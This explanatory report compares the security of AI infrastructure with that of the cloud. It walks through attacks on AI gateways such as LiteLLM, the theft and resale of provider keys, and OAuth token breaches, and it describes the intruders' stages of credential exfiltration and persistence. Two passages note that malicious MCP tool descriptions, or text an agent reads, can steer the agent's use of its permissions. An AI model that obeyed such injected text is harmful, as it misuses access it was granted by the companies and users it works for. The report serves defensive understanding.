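# Security failures of AI infrastructure: identity, network segmentation and supply chains compared with the cloud

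## The parts of an AI system and how they depend on one another

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software used to train, store, serve and connect AI models. It includes the servers and chips that run the models, the databases that supply them with documents, the programs that route requests, and the accounts and keys that give one part of the system access to another. If anyone can download a chatbot's conversation records from the internet, that is an infrastructure problem. The model's own behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, is a separate subject.

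Much AI infrastructure runs on cloud computing, in which customers rent computers, storage and software over a network from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Attackers have been breaking into rented systems for well over a decade, usually by using a stolen password or key, finding a service that its owner left open, or going through a supplier. Break-ins at AI systems often start the same way. How much of the earlier experience applies to an AI system depends on its parts and how they rely on one another.

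Security specialists describe the damage from a break-in as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of these terms from US law. Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authorization, integrity when someone changes or destroys it without authorization, and availability when people cannot access the information or the system. For a company's AI assistant, that could mean a leaked contract, an altered contract that leads to a wrong answer, or an outage. NIST grades each possible loss as low, moderate or high, and a system takes the highest grade of any information on it. Password files and cryptographic keys need protection that matches the most sensitive data the system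 handles. This rule matters for AI systems because they use many keys.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant how much notice the company must give to end a supplier's contract. The answer is in a PDF in the company's document store. The assistant uses a common design, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question before a model answers. The details vary by company, but the sequence is usually close to this one.

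The employee first logs in to the application, typically through the company's single sign-on service, which issues a session token. The token is a credential, which is any key, token or password that proves an identity to a system. The request crosses from the employee's laptop, which may be at home, into the company's application network. At this step, the company already trusts the outside vendor of the sign-on service and the maintainers of the open-source frameworks, such as LangChain, that developers use to build these applications. After this step, the employee's own identity may no longer determine access, because software mostly presents its own credentials, which security teams call non-human identities.

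To search documents by meaning, the application needs a model to turn the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. The application sends the question to an AI gateway, a service that routes requests to model providers and holds the providers' keys. The application presents a "virtual key" that the gateway issued, and the gateway replaces it with the real one before passing the request on, often outside the company's network. Applications therefore don't have to handle real keys, but the gateway collects those keys in one place. Microsoft (2026) listed provider keys, a master key, virtual-key records and a database connection string among the things that LiteLLM, a common open-source gateway, may hold. The company trusts two outside parties, the model provider and the gateway's maintainers, whose code handles every request.

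The next step is document retrieval, which relies on a searchable index. Software built this index earlier by splitting the company's documents into passages and turning each passage into a vector. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes this chain in detail. The application crosses into the network that holds the data and searches the index for the passages closest to the question. It usually uses its own database account, which can often read everything in the index, including personnel files. The suppliers at this step are the makers of the database software and of the model that produced the vectors.

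Before the software sends the passage to the model, it has to check that the employee is allowed to see the contract. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, explains that foundation models "have no concept of access control" over data in the model or in the request. A database can show a row to one user and refuse it to another, but a model has no such mechanism, and a passage in its input can turn up in its answer.

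The application then combines the question and the passages into one prompt and sends it, again through the gateway, to an inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. If another company runs the server, the credential is an API key issued by that company (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). If the company runs its own server, with software such as vLLM or Ollama, its administrators choose the credential and may not require one at all. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise frequently run such servers and often expose them to untrusted networks.

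The network boundary at this step also depends on the arrangement. The prompt may stay inside the company's own network or go over the internet to a model developer. With Amazon Bedrock, a platform that offers models from several developers, it goes to models inside Amazon's infrastructure, according to AWS's *Security* documentation for its application builder. In every case the company trusts whoever produced the model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A company with its own server also trusts the developers of the server software, the chip drivers and the container image, a package that holds a program and most of what it needs to run.

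Now suppose the employee adds, "and put the deadline in my calendar". The model cannot edit the calendar directly, so it outputs a structured request, which an adapter turns into an API call. The result goes back to the model as further input. A model with tools that let it take actions is an agent, and many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. The credential for the call might be a token that the employee granted for one calendar, or a service account with access to everyone's. The call goes either back into the company's internal systems or out to another software vendor. The company trusts that vendor and whoever wrote the tool connection. The trust in the tool connection is unusual because, as Yang and colleagues explain, each MCP tool comes with a description in ordinary language that the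 model takes in as trusted context. A malicious description can therefore steer the model even if the tool's code is clean.

Logs record all of this activity. Cesarano and Monperrus list requests, model outputs, retrieval results, tool calls, timings, errors and users' ratings, and note that developers feed this material back into training and testing. Each component writes to the log with its own credential, and engineers read it with theirs. The log may sit in a separate monitoring network or with an outside vendor. The contract passage that the application checked at retrieval therefore has a second copy under different permissions, and a company that restricts access to its documents but gives every engineer access to the logs still exposes the retrieved passages to all of those engineers.

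### Three classes of failure

Each step in this request relied on a credential, a boundary and a supplier, and each of these can fail.

An identity failure occurs when someone uses somebody else's credential, when a system does not require one, or when a credential gives more access than its task requires. The usual remedy for excess permissions is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. Segmentation divides networks and workloads so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. It fails when a component can be reached from places that don't need access to it. A supply chain failure comes from an outside software package, model file, tool or service that an attacker tampered with or that had a serious flaw to begin with. AI systems have many points where this can happen, since Cesarano and Monperrus found that a stack of 48 typical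 open-source projects pulls in more than 11,000 packages.

Cloud specialists already use similar classes. The US National Security Agency's *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) sorts cloud weaknesses into misconfiguration, poor access control, shared tenancy and supply chain. Poor access control is an identity failure. Shared tenancy, where several customers use the same machines, is a segmentation problem, and the separation between those customers is called tenant isolation. Misconfiguration is harder to place because it describes a cause. A wrong setting can give an account too much power or leave a database open to the internet. Dark Reading's *NSA Offers Guidance on Mitigating Cloud Flaws* reports that the agency rated misconfiguration the most widespread and least sophisticated of the four, and attacks across shared tenancy rare and difficult.

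Real incidents tend to combine these classes of failure. In one of three intrusions that Microsoft investigated, attackers targeted Kestra, a tool that runs automated workflows. Microsoft judged that they probably got in through a flaw that let them skip the login. They then ran commands through the workflow engine, which had access to the Docker socket, the control channel for the machine's containers (packaged programs that run apart from one another but share the host's operating system). They used the socket to inspect the settings of other containers, where administrators often keep passwords and cloud keys, and then installed a cryptocurrency miner. The suspected flaw was in a supplier's code and bypassed an identity check, and weak segmentation let the attackers reach the other containers' settings.

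A component's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. For the Kestra installation, this included the other containers reachable through the socket and everything their keys could unlock. Build pipelines, the automated steps that test, package, sign and publish software, have an especially large blast radius. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a single pipeline may build container images, publish packages, export trained models and deploy the settings of live services, and that it holds credentials for all of these jobs. The size of a blast radius depends more on permissions and network layout than on the flaw that let the attacker in, so two companies with the same bug can suffer very different losses.

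### A new layer on top of an old one

Most AI computing runs on cloud services, though the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five use some of that capacity themselves, so the figure overstates what they rent out. *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026), from the market research firm IDC, puts cloud and shared deployments at over 86% of spending on AI servers and storage. A company that calls a model over the internet usually relies on the cloud indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI.

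Surveys suggest that a typical large company has AI in several places, with different people responsible for each. Virtualization Review's *Global Survey* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 1,500 data and infrastructure specialists told Cloudera, a data software company, that they had moved AI workloads from public clouds back to private ones or to their own premises. Cisco's *Where should AI live?* reports that 96% of 1,201 IT leaders said they ran AI in a mixture of places, in research that the equipment maker commissioned. Both sponsors sell products to companies that run AI on their own premises. The surveys also count organizations that moved something, however little, so the results are compatible with most of the computing staying where it was.

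AI is also now common in the cloud. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, examined hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. Its *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* states that at least 81% of them used managed AI services, 90% ran self-hosted AI software and 80% contained MCP servers. The sample includes only cloud environments, so these figures don't measure how much AI runs elsewhere. Wiz regards them as lower bounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026).

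Comparing AI infrastructure with the cloud therefore means comparing a newer layer with the older one beneath it, which has a long public record. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributes 47.1% of the incidents it covers from the first half of 2025 to weak or absent credentials, and 29.4% to misconfigurations. In the second half, attackers turned to flaws in third-party software that customers had installed, and TechRadar reports that software vulnerabilities accounted for 44.5% of initial break-ins. Third-party flaws thus overtook weak or missing credentials for the first time since Google Cloud began the series in 2021. Google has an interest in saying that its own infrastructure remained secure throughout, as it does, but the NSA's *Top Ten Cloud Security Mitigation Strategies* also attributes many cloud breaches to customers' settings.

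The newer layer has no comparable record, partly because security scanners can miss vulnerable AI servers. Scanners identify a program by its characteristic responses and then check whether its version is on a list of vulnerable ones. Yang and colleagues found that the mainstream databases largely lack entries for AI software. Many AI projects also number their releases in ways that scanners cannot put in order. For example, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, labels its builds with codes such as b7824.

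### Who secures what

Cloud providers and their customers divide security between them under the shared responsibility model. The provider always secures the buildings and physical machines, while the customer always looks after its own data, accounts and devices and decides who has access. Responsibility for the rest depends on the type of service. A customer that rents bare servers must secure the operating system, the network rules and every application, while a customer that rents a finished product such as email mainly has to configure it and control access. The NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that customers often assume the provider does more than it does. Cloud platforms "do what they're told" without anyone at the provider checking the instruction, and the provider has no duty to notice when an attacker exploits a customer's mistake.

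Microsoft applies the same scheme to AI, where duties also shift with the type of service. The table below shows roughly how they divide for a model that the customer runs on rented servers and for a managed AI platform, based on the NSA's and Microsoft's accounts. The last column extends the same reasoning to a model that a separate developer offers over an API.

| What needs securing | Self-hosted model on rented servers | Managed AI platform | Model reached over an API |
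|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machines, isolation between customers | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Model developer and its cloud provider |
| Operating system under the model | Customer | Cloud provider | Model developer |
| Inference server, including patches and login | Customer | Cloud provider | Model developer |
| Model weights | Customer | Cloud provider; shared if the customer tunes the model | Model developer |
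| Application, retrieval and tools | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Data, accounts, keys and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The bottom two rows are the same in every column, and they cover most of the employee's request: the login, the check on who may see the contract, the calendar token and, in most setups, the logs. A company that moves to a managed platform or an API no longer has to run the inference server, but it remains responsible for almost everything else. When Microsoft sells a finished assistant such as Copilot, it also takes over the application, and it recommends that customers start with such products. The advice suits Microsoft's business, but it is reasonable for a company without the staff to secure a server. Even with a finished assistant, the customer governs its own data and decides who can use the assistant.

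A customer that uses a model through an API has a contract with the model developer, which in turn has one with a cloud provider that the customer may never deal with. The NSA notes that cloud customers usually cannot test a provider's underlying infrastructure and have to rely on outside assessments. The API customer is in a weaker position still, because it has no contract with the cloud provider.

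Self-hosting puts the most work on the customer, and some companies do it without having decided to. Wiz found that 68% of organizations with self-hosted models had received them inside third-party software, and suggests that some may not fully realize they are running one. The customer is still responsible for patching the inference server and putting a login on it.

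## Stolen keys and the gateways that store them

A company has to protect its own keys however it gets its models, and it soon has many. If twenty teams each sign up separately with three model providers, sixty keys end up in programs, settings files and laptops, and nobody can easily tell who is spending what. With an AI gateway, the company needs only three provider keys, which it keeps in one place, and each team gets a virtual key instead. Administrators can set a budget for each virtual key, limit it to certain models and cancel it without disturbing the other teams.

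To do this, the gateway also needs a master key, which administrators use to create virtual keys and change settings, and a database that records the virtual keys and often the provider keys. The gateway logs in to the database with a connection string, a line of text containing the database's address and password. Its machine is very valuable to an attacker because of the credentials the database holds. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig, observes that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap, an Anthropic key with administrative rights and a credential for Amazon's Bedrock.

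*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM runs in about a third of the cloud environments Wiz can see. Wiz's researchers tested 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways, and 9.6% either accepted the default master key or required no login. Until LiteLLM's developers changed this, a gateway without a login treated every visitor as an administrator. An attacker could get into these gateways without stealing a key, because the owners had never set a key of their own.

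Keys also leak through carelessness and logging. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces a poisoned release of LiteLLM in October 2026 to a master key that someone had put in a public code repository in May. In March, LiteLLM reported that some customers' content filters had caused the gateway to copy whole requests, including callers' keys, into its spending logs and monitoring records, where anyone with access could read the keys.

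### Flaws in the gateway's code

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the gateway software. Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a CVE number, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws it knows attackers have used. When CISA adds a flaw, it sets a deadline for federal agencies to deal with it.

CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in how LiteLLM checks a caller's key. The gateway looked up the key in its database by pasting the caller's text straight into the query, so an attacker could send text that the database would treat as further instructions. Programmers have known about this technique, called SQL injection, since the late 1990s. The attacker needed no valid key, because the flaw was in the key check itself. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker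 could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it.

LiteLLM's developers published the flaw on their own project page on April 20, 2026, and GitHub added it to its global database, which many security tools monitor, on April 24. Clark's team saw the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours later, a little over five days after the developers' notice. The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When one table name failed, the attacker tried again with the unusual capitalization that LiteLLM uses, so the person or program responsible probably knew LiteLLM's code. Clark saw no use of stolen keys afterwards and did not confirm that the attacker had obtained any. CISA listed the flaw on May 8 and gave agencies three days to address it.

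The second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in the feature for testing a connection to an MCP tool before saving it. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's machine, and the test started whatever program the caller named. Any valid gateway key was enough to run the test, even one with few permissions (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone with an ordinary team's virtual key could therefore run commands on the machine that stored every other team's keys. Only administrators could save a connection, and the developers fixed the flaw by restricting the test to administrators too.

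A third flaw, CVE-2026-48710, removed the need for a key. It was in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM and many other AI programs use. An attacker could get past the login by changing the part of a web request that names the site it is meant for. In *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, says it confirmed on June 1 that the two flaws worked together, allowing anyone on the internet to run commands on a vulnerable gateway.

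CISA listed CVE-2026-42271 on June 8, seven weeks after its disclosure, and set a deadline of June 22. It was unclear at the time whether attackers were using the combination or had obtained valid keys, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Version 1.83.7 of LiteLLM fixed both this flaw and the SQL injection, and Clark was urging users to install it on April 27, six weeks before CISA's listing.

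For the login bypass, Horizon3.ai told users to install version 1.83.7 and update Starlette separately. LiteLLM, however, says version 1.84.0 addressed the bypass, and that only gateways meeting three specific conditions were vulnerable. A company that installed 1.83.7 in April and did nothing else may still have been exposed.

Shriki describes another error in LiteLLM's login, CVE-2026-59822. The gateway accepts its own keys but also passes on tokens for outside services such as GitHub. If a token failed the gateway's check, the software treated it as a token for one of those services and opened a session anyway. Even a one-letter token worked. An attacker could then use any tools the company had made available to all callers, which might include a database or a code repository.

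Wiz saw attackers use this flaw against decoy gateways it had set up. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on September 2, in a batch of seven that also included the Starlette flaw and one in Kestra, the workflow tool in another of Microsoft's cases. Forkast describes the batch as the first in which AI components made up nearly half of the entries.

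According to *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026), on November 26 the company VulnCheck listed another command-execution flaw in LiteLLM as exploited, but CISA had not done so by December 9. On December 6, the threat-tracking company OffSeq (2026) recorded a critical flaw that lets anyone read files from the gateway without logging in.

These errors are mistakes in checking who is calling and what that caller may do. They have little to do with AI, and similar ones turn up in ordinary web software. Dholakia and Jaffer list several more in *Security Update* that LiteLLM fixed in the spring, including a settings page that any user with a key could change. By then, LiteLLM's founders had hired auditors and begun paying outside researchers for reports, so the list is long partly because of closer inspection. Competing gateways aren't necessarily safer, since fewer people may have inspected them.

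LiteLLM now also distributes fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. Attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw, and LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this much faster. Organizations with access to the registry get time to update before the fix is public, but everyone else waits longer for it.

### One intrusion, stage by stage

Microsoft's August 2026 account of three intrusions describes what attackers did after entering a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that they came in through the gateway's exposed interface. It did not establish the exact route, but considers the evidence consistent with the combination that Horizon3.ai had tested.

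The attackers' first program searched for secrets in the gateway's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Administrators often put passwords there because it is easy and keeps the passwords out of the code. The attackers' program collected anything that looked like a key, token or password, including the master key and the database connection string, and sent it to a server the attackers controlled. It had several ways of sending the data in case the network blocked one.

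Next, the attackers downloaded more software and gave it names like those of ordinary parts of the operating system. This software checked whether it could get administrator rights and looked for other criminals' cryptocurrency mining programs. It deleted the scheduled tasks that would have restarted those programs and adjusted the processor to mine faster.

The attackers then logged in to the database as the gateway, using the connection string they already had. The database ran on a separate Azure service, so controlling the gateway's machine did not by itself give them access to the data. They copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys, which could also include provider keys, and sent the results out in small pieces.

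Finally, to make sure they could return, the attackers added their own remote login key to a service account, disguised their programs as system services and marked files so that an ordinary delete command would fail. Updating LiteLLM at this point would have blocked their original way in, but they could still have logged in with the key they had added. The stolen provider keys would also have kept working until somebody revoked them with each provider.

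Microsoft recommends treating a gateway as a "Tier-0" system, meaning one of the few systems that control access to everything else. It advises companies to keep provider keys in a dedicated secret store, which releases them on request, instead of in environment variables. This would have stopped the first program from collecting all the keys at once. But the gateway must still be able to fetch the keys, so an attacker who controls it can usually fetch them too. The store can at least record each request and cut off a gateway that makes unusual requests. Microsoft also recommends blocking outgoing connections except to the services the gateway needs, which would have made it harder to send the stolen keys out.

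### Intercepting new keys

In Microsoft's second case, the attackers targeted RAGFlow, a program that searches documents and passes the results to a model. RAGFlow stores the provider keys of the teams that use it, and the attackers wanted keys that users had not yet entered.

Microsoft first saw the RAGFlow server fetch a web address supplied by the attackers, who were probably testing whether the server would make requests for them. Several days later, the attackers were running their own code inside the application. Microsoft lists several known flaws that could explain this but has low confidence in any one of them.

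The code attached itself to the function that saves a provider's settings. Whenever someone entered a new key, the attackers received a copy with the provider's name, the model and the address of the service. If the copying failed, the code hid the error, so users saw nothing unusual. The attackers also altered the program's startup files so their code would load again after a restart. Microsoft found no mining software in this case.

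A company that suspected theft had to remove the hidden code, or rebuild the application from a clean copy, before taking the usual step of replacing its keys. Otherwise, any new keys it entered through RAGFlow would have gone to the attackers.

### How stolen access becomes money

Anyone who holds a provider key can use it, and the model provider bills the key's owner for the amount of text the model reads and writes. LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Sysdig named it in 2024, when the attackers were mostly individuals using stolen accounts.

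The theft of AI access has since become a resale business. Sysdig describes a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which criminals scanned the internet for AI services that required no login, checked which models each one offered and how well it worked, and sold access. Criminals can test and resell stolen keys in the same way. Smith reports in *AI Token Jacking* that Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks research team, found that criminals fed stolen keys into unofficial resale services within minutes of obtaining them. The buyer sends a request to the reseller, whose software forwards it with a stolen key, so the provider sees what looks like a normal request from a paying customer.

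Large bills can build up before the owner notices. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found cases of over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and that some victims' charges reached $1 million before they cut off the access. Unit 42 also saw a case of nearly $1 million. These are the worst incidents investigators encountered, so they don't indicate what a typical victim loses.

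The thieves earn much less than their victims pay. David gives the example of Jet Night, a service that Google believes runs on stolen keys and that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month. A single victim can lose $100,000 in a day, enough to pay for nearly 1,700 monthly subscriptions. Resellers can charge so little because they have almost no costs of their own.

Besides reselling stolen keys, attackers use them to run their own AI workloads, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Others generate AI usage just to increase the victim's bill, which the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting", as Business Standard (2026) reports. Stolen keys can also be used for distillation, in which a developer collects a huge number of a model's answers to train a competing model. The keys help the developer hide who is asking and get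 around limits on each account.

OpenCode, which makes a coding assistant, offers an optional service called Console that stores a customer's provider keys so that team members can use the models without seeing the keys. This makes Console a gateway that another company runs. On the night of October 16, 2026, an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Keys that users kept on their own computers were not affected. OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection.

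Several users reported charges they had not incurred, ranging from about €200 to $1,700. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used the keys, so only the users' reports link these charges to the breach.

The Console had the usual controls of a gateway, but they could not protect a provider key once it was stolen. Deleting the key from the Console did not revoke it at the provider, and a thief could bypass the Console's budget by sending requests directly to the provider. Only the provider's own dashboard could cancel the key or cap its spending. A company that runs its own gateway also needs a spending limit at the provider, because limits on virtual keys protect it only if a virtual key leaks.

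Within three weeks, Northflank and Trigger.dev had also disclosed breaches. Northflank hosts customers' applications, and Trigger.dev runs their background tasks and AI workflows. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) places both breaches in a wave of attacks in which hackers harvested AI access tokens and used AI tools to work faster. Neither company is primarily an AI gateway, but platforms that run customers' programs often store the keys those programs need to call models. A company that keeps its own gateway secure may therefore still have copies of its provider keys stored with several other suppliers.

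### Capital One and the borrowed role

The best-known cloud breach of this kind occurred in 2019 at Capital One, a US bank that kept credit card applications in Amazon's cloud. Amazon already had a way to avoid storing permanent keys on servers. An administrator assigns a server a role, which is a set of permissions, and the server requests temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. Only the server can reach that address, so the metadata service did not require a password.

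Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, searched for customers with misconfigured servers. In March 2019, she found a Capital One firewall server that would forward a request to an address she chose. In an attack called server-side request forgery, she had the server send a request to the metadata service, which returned the credentials of the firewall's role because the request came from inside.

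The role had far more permissions than a firewall needed. Thompson used its credentials to list the bank's more than 700 storage folders and then copied data from them. Capital One had encrypted the data but acknowledged that this access also let her decrypt it. The bank learned of the theft only in July, when an outsider tipped it off about material posted on GitHub.

The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data included roughly 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's federal regulator, fined it $80 million in 2020, and Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' claims. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022. Prosecutors said she had also used victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, as the LiteLLM attackers did seven years later.

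Amazon introduced a new version of the metadata service in November 2019. A program now has to request a token, using a less common type of web request, and then present that token when it asks for credentials. An attacker who can only make a server fetch a URL cannot complete these steps. The old version kept working until customers turned it off, and the new one did nothing about roles with too many permissions.

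An AI gateway can reopen this path because its purpose is to forward requests. Shriki found that LiteLLM lets an administrator define routes without checking where they lead, and that an attacker could use such a route to steal the gateway's cloud credentials. LiteLLM's developers left the feature unchanged because they don't consider it a vulnerability, since only someone with administrative access can use it. That position is reasonable for a gateway with a strong master key, but anyone on the internet had administrative access to the gateways that still accepted the default key.

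The table compares what one type of stolen credential opened in each case.

| Case | Stolen credential | What it opened | How the owner could end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Temporary credentials of one server's role | Storage folders with data on about 106 million people | Fix the firewall and reduce the role's permissions |
| LiteLLM gateway | Database connection string | Virtual keys and model settings, possibly with provider keys | Remove the attackers' software, change the database password and replace every key |
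| RAGFlow | Provider keys, as users entered them | Paid use of models at each provider | Remove the hidden code, then replace the keys |
| OpenCode Console | Customers' provider keys, if the intruder copied them | Paid use of models on many customers' accounts | Each customer revokes its own keys |

Capital One's loss did more harm to people, and the bank could not undo it because it could not recall the copied data. A stolen provider key mostly exposes its owner to charges, which stop when the provider cancels the key. But a key with administrative rights may also give access to files and settings that the customer keeps with the provider, and a gateway key may give access to internal tools.

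The stolen AI keys were also harder to contain in other ways. Capital One's credentials came from one cloud provider and expired within hours, although Thompson could request new ones while the firewall remained faulty. A typical AI provider key has no expiry date and works from any computer. A gateway may also hold keys for a dozen providers, each with its own dashboard, and the owner has to know about every key to revoke them all.

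Least privilege would have prevented most of the damage at Capital One, because a firewall does not need to read credit card applications. A gateway, however, does need the provider keys, so its owner cannot remove them. The owner can still limit the damage from a stolen key by using separate provider keys for different teams, giving them no administrative rights and setting a spending limit on each at the provider.

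## Permissions given to AI agents and connected applications

An agent that works with a company's email, files or customer records needs permission to use those systems as well as a provider key. An employee often grants that permission by clicking "Allow".

AI agents and connected applications usually get their permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets people connect one service to another without handing over a password. Suppose an employee wants to connect an AI assistant to a Google mailbox. The assistant sends the employee to Google's login page, where Google checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. Google then lists the permissions the assistant requests. If the employee agrees, Google gives the assistant an access token, which typically lasts about an hour. Google often adds a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens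 without asking the employee again.

Security teams call this delegated access. It is safer than sharing a password because the employee can cut off one application without affecting the others, and the application gets only the permissions on the list. But a refresh token may work for months after the employee has stopped using the assistant. The second factor no longer helps, because Google checked it before issuing the token. An application normally has to present its own key along with the refresh token, but an attacker who has broken into the application can often take both.

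Agents also tend to get more permissions than their tasks require. Shashwat Sehgal, who runs the access control company P0 Security, argues in TechNadu's *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security* that developers give agents broad access because they cannot predict every action an agent may need to take. An ordinary calendar program has fixed functions, so its developer can work out the permissions in advance.

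### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift is an AI agent that chats with visitors on companies' websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of sales and support requests, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for all those customers.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had also copied secrets from environment variables, as the LiteLLM attackers did a year later. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

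The attacker used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), an advisory from Google's security teams, concluded that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce records and searched them for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift.

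Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days working out how much data was there and how fast Salesforce would let a program copy it. On August 17, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send it credentials, but some had pasted them into support requests. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

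Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, and Salesloft later replaced the keys Drift itself presented, which made the stolen tokens useless. Customers who had connected Drift with ordinary API keys still had to revoke those themselves at each service. Cloudflare heard about the problem only on August 23, six days after the export. Credentials inside the stolen records kept working even after Drift's tokens were revoked, until their owners changed them.

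The theft did not involve Drift's AI chat agent, and a supplier of ordinary software with the same tokens would have exposed its customers in the same way.

### An AI tool that one employee connected

The breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, began with an office suite that the company had not bought. The startup Context.ai released the suite in June 2025, with agents that built documents and could act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai (2026) says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's email and documents in Google Workspace.

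Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which shutting down the environment had not revoked.

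The attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account, according to Vercel (2026). The attacker then reached Vercel's internal systems and customers' environment variables, and decrypted the variables that customers had not marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It told customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, since any keys in them might still open other systems. Vercel closed the incident on October 16.

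In their statements, Context.ai emphasizes Vercel's settings and Vercel emphasizes the break-in at Context.ai, but both mattered. The stolen token would have been far less useful if Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, or if the employee had granted access to only one document.

### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

The closest cloud precedent is a series of data thefts in 2024 from companies that used Snowflake to store and analyze data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that Mandiant traced every case it handled to customers' stolen credentials, mostly taken by password-stealing malware. At least one infection dated back to November 2020, according to CyberMaterial (2024). The stolen passwords were still enough to log in because customers had not changed them, required a second factor or restricted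 logins to trusted locations.

The attackers demanded money not to publish the data. Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in the case, which involved more than 165 organizations. He admitted to stealing call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers (Krebs on Security (2026)). The US Justice Department puts the companies' losses at over $9.5 million, not counting harm to their customers. Moucka made at least $495,000.

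The Snowflake passwords, like the tokens stolen from Drift, stayed valid long after anyone had a reason to trust them. Requiring a second factor would have stopped many of the Snowflake logins but not the use of Drift's tokens. Restricting access to known internet addresses would have helped in both cases. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, so a customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses could have blocked an attacker connecting from elsewhere.

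The Snowflake thefts also took more work per victim than the Salesloft thefts. The Snowflake attackers needed a working password for every customer, and they gathered these from years of malware infections. At Salesloft, one break-in gave the attackers tokens for hundreds of companies, some of which may have had strong password policies.

### Misusing a permission without stealing it

An agent decides what to do partly by reading text, much of which outsiders write. An attacker who can get the agent to read a message may therefore be able to control how it uses its permissions, without holding its token.

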